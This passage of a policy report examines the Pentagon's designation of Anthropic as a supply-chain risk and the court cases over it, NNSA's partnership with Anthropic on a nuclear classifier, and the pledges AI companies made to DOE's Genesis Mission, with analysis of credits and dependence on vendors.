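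But the Pentagon had issued a parallel designation under a different law, and challenges to that one go to the federal appeals court in Washington. PBS reported that the court had already refused to protect Anthropic while it considered the case. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

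The government has so far lost in court over the order that applied to DOE, but one of the Pentagon's designations remains in effect. That designation matters less to DOE's own use of Claude, though it may still worry a laboratory that does a lot of military work.

### Whether the laboratories stopped using Claude

The order was in force for about five weeks, from 27 February until the injunction took effect in early April. If the laboratories followed the rest of the government, any interruption was probably short. Some may never have stopped using Claude, since DOE announced a review rather than a ban. But it is unclear how the review ended, and the injunction did not require DOE to keep a supplier it no longer wanted.

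Even less is publicly known about whether NNSA's red teaming stopped, continued or resumed. The spokesperson's statement in March did not mention it. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the White House named Anthropic among the companies contributing to the Genesis Mission. This is indirect evidence that the wider relationship survived and that DOE was willing to work with Anthropic again, but it doesn't show that NNSA was testing Anthropic's newer models.

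The order did not affect the classifier at first, because Anthropic runs it and the order only restricted what federal agencies could use. Without NNSA's help, it would probably become less effective over time, because Anthropic cannot determine alone which new kinds of question the classifier should cover.

### Which roles NNSA and the laboratories play

The classifier is strong evidence of the partner role. NNSA supplied knowledge that Anthropic lacked, checked the results, and helped produce a tool that Anthropic deployed on its own service. OpenAI's projects with Los Alamos have no comparable public result. However, the credit belongs mainly to NNSA, and Anthropic did not name the laboratories involved, so it is hard to say what any one of them contributed.

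The Livermore, Berkeley and Idaho laboratories are Anthropic customers. The Treasury's experience suggests that a customer can replace Claude without much trouble, at least for coding. Anthropic would find it much harder to replace NNSA, because few other organisations can lawfully check a model's answers about nuclear weapons.

The secure environment was for testing models that Anthropic had already trained. Neither NNSA nor the laboratories hosted or led Claude's development. Trump threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" to make the company comply, but the dispute was about what the military could do with Claude, not what Anthropic should train next.

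## What AI companies have offered and asked for under the Genesis Mission

OpenAI and Anthropic built up their work with the laboratories through separate deals. Since November 2025 DOE has also run the Genesis Mission, a single programme through which any company can offer models, computing or staff to all 17 laboratories. By October 2026 companies had pledged the programme at least $2.4 billion, much of it as credits for their own products.

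### What the executive order directs DOE to build

*Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), the order President Trump signed on 24 November 2025, directs the energy secretary to build and run an "American Science and Security Platform". The platform is to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and secure cloud computing with federal scientific data, AI agents that automate research, and laboratories where robots carry out experiments. It must also offer "domain-specific foundation models", which are large models for a single field of science that researchers can adapt to many tasks.

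DOE had 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific challenges, and on 12 February it announced 26, according to the University of Washington's *Energy Department launches Genesis Mission Consortium* (2026). It had until 21 August 2026, 270 days after the order, to try to show the platform working on at least one challenge. The order provided no new money, so this work depended on what Congress had appropriated.

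The order covers companies as "external partners" that have advanced AI, data or computing. DOE must write standard agreements for sharing data and models with them, decide who owns any inventions, and vet everyone who wants access.

The order therefore gives DOE the lead on models for science, but it does not direct the department to build a general-purpose model to rival Claude or GPT. It also does not rule out DOE hosting a company's model. The platform's computers must be able to support "large-scale model training", so a company could in principle train a frontier model on them. But the platform also includes cloud computing, which may well run in a company's own data centre.

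It is also unclear whose models will be at the centre of the platform. Slides in Idaho National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission* (2026) describe an "intelligence layer" that DOE will train with the laboratories' data and expertise. This could be a new model, whose development a laboratory might lead, or a company's finished model with some further training, in which case the laboratory would be a customer.

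### The memoranda of December 2025

On 18 December 2025 DOE announced that 24 organisations had signed MOUs. DOE's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, xAI and Amazon Web Services (AWS) among the signatories, along with chipmakers such as NVIDIA and AMD. Some signatories already had projects with the laboratories, while others had only answered a DOE request for information. DOE described the signatories as "interested in collaborating", which was more accurate than White House science policy director Michael Kratsios's description of the result as "24 new research partnerships".

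Such a memorandum commits the two sides to very little. OpenAI describes its own as a framework for sharing information and a way to "discuss and develop potential follow-on agreements". Any project, for example on fusion, would need a separate agreement. On that description, OpenAI doesn't have to deliver anything and DOE doesn't have to buy anything. DOE's announcement gave no sums, deadlines or deliverables for any of the 24.

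The wording of the memoranda varied. Radical AI, a New York company with a robotic materials laboratory and no active DOE projects, "went back and forth" with the department to adapt its memorandum to its expertise, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push*. Larger companies may also have negotiated changes.

DOE was still asking industry for ideas when it announced the memoranda. One request for information, open until 14 January 2026, was titled "Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models". Another, on AI for national security, was open until 23 January. The first title suggests that DOE wanted partners to develop models with, not only suppliers of finished ones, although a request for information doesn't commit DOE to anything.

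### What each company offered

Anthropic said it "seeks to provide" DOE researchers with Claude and a team of engineers. It wrote of "potential future arrangements", so this was an offer and not yet a project. The engineers would build agents for DOE's priorities, add specialist skills to Claude, and connect it to scientific instruments. They may be more useful to a laboratory than the licences, since fitting a model to an old microscope or a custom database takes skilled work. Anthropic also planned to use what it learned to improve its tools, which would make the laboratories partners.

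Google provided something specific sooner. On the day of the announcement, Google DeepMind, its AI research arm, opened an accelerated access programme for scientists at all 17 laboratories. The programme began with AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on Google's Gemini model that helps researchers develop hypotheses. Google Cloud offered the laboratories Gemini for Government, the public-agency version of its general-purpose assistant.

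xAI signed a memorandum, but its plans are harder to make out. PYMNTS's *24 Companies Join US Genesis Mission to Harness AI for Science* collected statements from Anthropic, AWS, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and NVIDIA, and none from xAI.

The offers became more detailed at a Genesis Mission summit on 22 July 2026. OpenAI promised about 2,000 researchers a total of $4 million of access to Codex, its coding agent, or roughly $2,000 each (*Advancing the next era of national science*, 2026). It committed another $3 million of model use to two research campaigns, one of which would look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures and practical pressures. The other would map which scientific problems AI can already help solve with existing data and which still need new experiments. OpenAI also offered selected researchers its specialised biology model, GPT-Rosalind, and more access to its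 advanced cybersecurity capabilities for defensive work.

Google made a broader offer in July. *Accelerating the frontiers of scientific discovery* (Kohli and Narain, 2026) promised tens of thousands of laboratory staff, including administrators, one year of Gemini for Government. Researchers with Genesis awards would also get science tools such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, and AlphaEvolve, which designs algorithms.

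Google executives Kohli and Narain gave the example of researchers at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado, who used Gemini to cut the time needed to calibrate a microscope from over 90 minutes to about 13. The manual steps needed to focus an image fell from as many as 50 to two. This is Google's account of its own product, but the laboratory's scientist is quoted by name and the saving is easy to check.

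Microsoft pledged cloud credits and engineers, and set up an office to handle all its Genesis work. The first projects in Microsoft's *Powering America’s Genesis Mission* (2026) include battery materials at Pacific Northwest, detection of biological threats at Livermore, and paperwork for licensing nuclear reactors at Idaho.

### Adding up the pledges

DOE set up the Genesis Mission Consortium in February 2026 as a single point of contact for companies and other outside organisations. According to the Department of Energy, the consortium is run by TechWerx, an intermediary that the non-profit research institute RTI International operates for DOE. On the day of the July summit, the Department of Energy (2026) announced that consortium members had committed more than $800 million. Wilkinson reported that in October the White House announced $2.4 billion from 11 partners.

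| Announced | Company | Amount | Form | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Microsoft | $60 million | $40 million in credits, $20 million in engineering help | Three years for the credits |
| July | Google | $40 million | AI use and cloud credits | One year for Gemini access |
| July | OpenAI | Up to $14.5 million | $7 million in free use, up to $7.5 million in discounts | Not given |
| October | NVIDIA | $1 billion | Support for universities, quantum computing and government cloud providers | Five years |
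| October | AMD | $500 million | AI tools and computing credits | Not given |
| October | OpenAI | $200 million | AI tools and computing credits | Not given |
| October | Anthropic | $150 million | AI tools and computing credits | Not given |
| October | Google | $150 million | AI tools and computing credits | Not given |
| October | Six other partners | About $400 million together | AI tools and computing credits | Not given |

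*Trump to unveil $2.4B in AI credits to boost federal research* (Constantin, 2026) attributed the whole $2.4 billion to the five largest donors. Their pledges add up to $2.0 billion, so the other six partners must account for the rest.

It is unclear whether October's total includes July's. Companies have pledged $2.4 billion if it includes all of July's, and more than $3.2 billion if the two are separate. Either way, most of what OpenAI and Google promised in October must be new, because their itemised July pledges were much smaller. The July pledges by Microsoft, Google and OpenAI in the table total about $115 million, around a seventh of the $800 million DOE announced that month. DOE did not itemise the rest.

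NVIDIA's $1 billion over five years works out at $200 million a year. The company has not disclosed how it will divide the money between its three uses, according to Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years*. Some of it will support cloud providers, the kind of business that buys NVIDIA's chips. If the other October pledges also run for five years, the total comes to about $480 million a year. That is hard to compare with the "more than $5 billion" in federal commitments in the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), a figure that covers more than 15 agencies.

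Cash seems to be a small part of the pledges. DOE listed "direct funding" among the July commitments, after credits, model access and expertise, but gave no amount. Credits usually cost a company less than their face value. In a hypothetical case where running a model costs half of what the company charges, a pledge of $150 million in credits would cost it $75 million if scientists used all of them and $37.5 million if they used half.

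Credits also don't guarantee that a computer will be available when a scientist needs it. Companies sell the same computer time to customers, and Constantin reported that nobody had explained how the companies would reserve any for researchers.

### Why companies give credits away

The generous reading is that the companies are supporting public science. Many researchers could not pay for heavy use of frontier models from their grants, and a laboratory can't easily hire engineers who know these systems well. OpenAI's superconductor campaign might fail, so it seems a poor choice of project if the company only wanted a quick sale.

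Several of the offers nevertheless look like a supplier's efforts to build a market. OpenAI will give researchers up to $10 million of model use if they spend $2.5 million, which is a 75% discount. Google's free year of Gemini is long enough for tens of thousands of people to come to rely on it. DOE will then have to pay, negotiate an extension or withdraw access. Microsoft ended its announcement by inviting readers to contact their "Microsoft account team". Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, called Microsoft's $60 million a "drop in the bucket" but thought the company wanted to be near the front of the effort.

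Taking part can also improve companies' access to public funding. DOE required large teams applying for one $293 million round of Genesis grants to have a private-sector partner. More companies than universities, laboratories or non-profits took part in the first 278 awards, according to Wilkinson.

In return, the companies mostly ask for access to people and facilities. In December OpenAI wrote that its science work depends on "close engagement with domain experts" and on "world-class scientific infrastructure". Such access also gives companies feedback from scientists on their models, as the AI Jam did in 2025.

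The companies may also want political goodwill. President Trump was due to announce the $2.4 billion at a Washington summit where the heads of NVIDIA and AMD and a co-founder of Google were to receive the National Medal of Science. Anthropic had good reason to seek goodwill in government when its pledge became public, 13 days after an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk.

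A company can have both motives, and a self-interested gift can still produce good science. But the offers better fit the view that the companies are acting as suppliers, because they mostly cover use of the donor's own products, some for a limited time. A donor interested only in research would give at least some scientists money to spend on whichever tools suited them.

### Data access and dependence on vendors

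The main worry about data is that companies could use publicly funded results to improve commercial models. In the executive order, Trump told DOE to set "uniform and stringent" rules for outsiders who use federal data, models or computers, including rules on classified information and exports. But the order neither allows nor forbids companies to train their general-purpose models on the laboratories' data, leaving that to DOE's data-use agreement with each partner.

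Some of the companies also worry about dependence on vendors. Together AI, a consortium member, sells computing for open models. Its chief executive, Vipul Ved Prakash, argues in BriefGlance's *Open-Source AI to Power US Plan to Double Scientific Output* that scientists need to see inside the models they use and adapt them to their fields. He would profit if DOE agreed, but his point is fair. A researcher who reaches a result with a closed model may be unable to repeat the work after the company retires that model.

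A laboratory that uses credits has less control over the model than Los Alamos has over its copy of o3, because the model runs on the company's servers. Access can end when the credits run out, the company changes its terms, or the government orders agencies to stop using the model, as it did with Claude in February 2026. Anthropic and Google would like to help build agents that run a laboratory's instruments, and these would be harder to replace than a coding assistant.

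DOE has taken some precautions. It said in December that anything made for the Genesis Mission would be "architecture-agnostic", which presumably means it should work on more than one company's hardware. It also signed up many competing suppliers. These steps protect the department better than they protect individual laboratories, which may still build their work around a single model. Anthropic's plan to connect Claude to instruments through the Model Context Protocol would help here, because the protocol is an open standard that rival developers also support.

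Another complaint is that the office of Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, is diverting research funds to it. Gil has rejected reports of this, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). If funds were diverted, the companies' donations would not replace them, because a laboratory can't use computing credits to pay a technician or repair an X-ray source.

### What the companies' offers imply about hosting and leading

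In their December and July announcements, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft did not offer to train a frontier model at a laboratory or to let a laboratory direct one. This is only weak evidence that they oppose these arrangements, since a company announcing a donation has little reason to discuss where it will train its next model. But the announcements show how the companies see the division of labour with the laboratories.

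OpenAI gave the most explicit division of roles in its July statement. In it, government coordinates priorities and invests in shared infrastructure, laboratories and universities "define important problems and uphold scientific standards", and industry supplies "frontier capabilities, engineering expertise, and deployment at scale". Under this division, scientists would lead the research while companies continued to make the models. On the day it announced its memorandum, OpenAI also sent the White House recommendations on science policy, which it summarised as a case for giving scientists access to frontier models, computing and real research settings.

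Google seems to want a larger role as a supplier. Kohli and Narain wrote that Gemini for Government could serve as "an AI backbone for the DOE". If that happened, DOE would be unusually dependent on Google. Its size would give it considerable bargaining power, but it would have no control over how Google develops Gemini. Microsoft proposed joint research, which is closer to a partnership, at least for those projects. Its researchers and DOE's scientific leaders would develop the research problems together, and the two sides would agree on who owns the results.

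OpenAI has offered trusted laboratory leaders early access to selected models and features so that they can prepare "workflows, evaluations, and infrastructure". This could also change the laboratories' role, making them full partners if their evaluations led OpenAI to fix a model before releasing it.

The government's own plans follow a similar division. Under the challenges the White House announced in July, the Department of Veterans Affairs will use its health records and DOE's supercomputers to train models that detect disease earlier, and DOE and the Department of Transportation will create foundation models for buildings and infrastructure. For microelectronics, DOE intends to pair "frontier AI" with data from chip fabrication and testing. Federal agencies would direct the work on the specialised models, but the White House did not propose that any laboratory develop the frontier AI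 itself.
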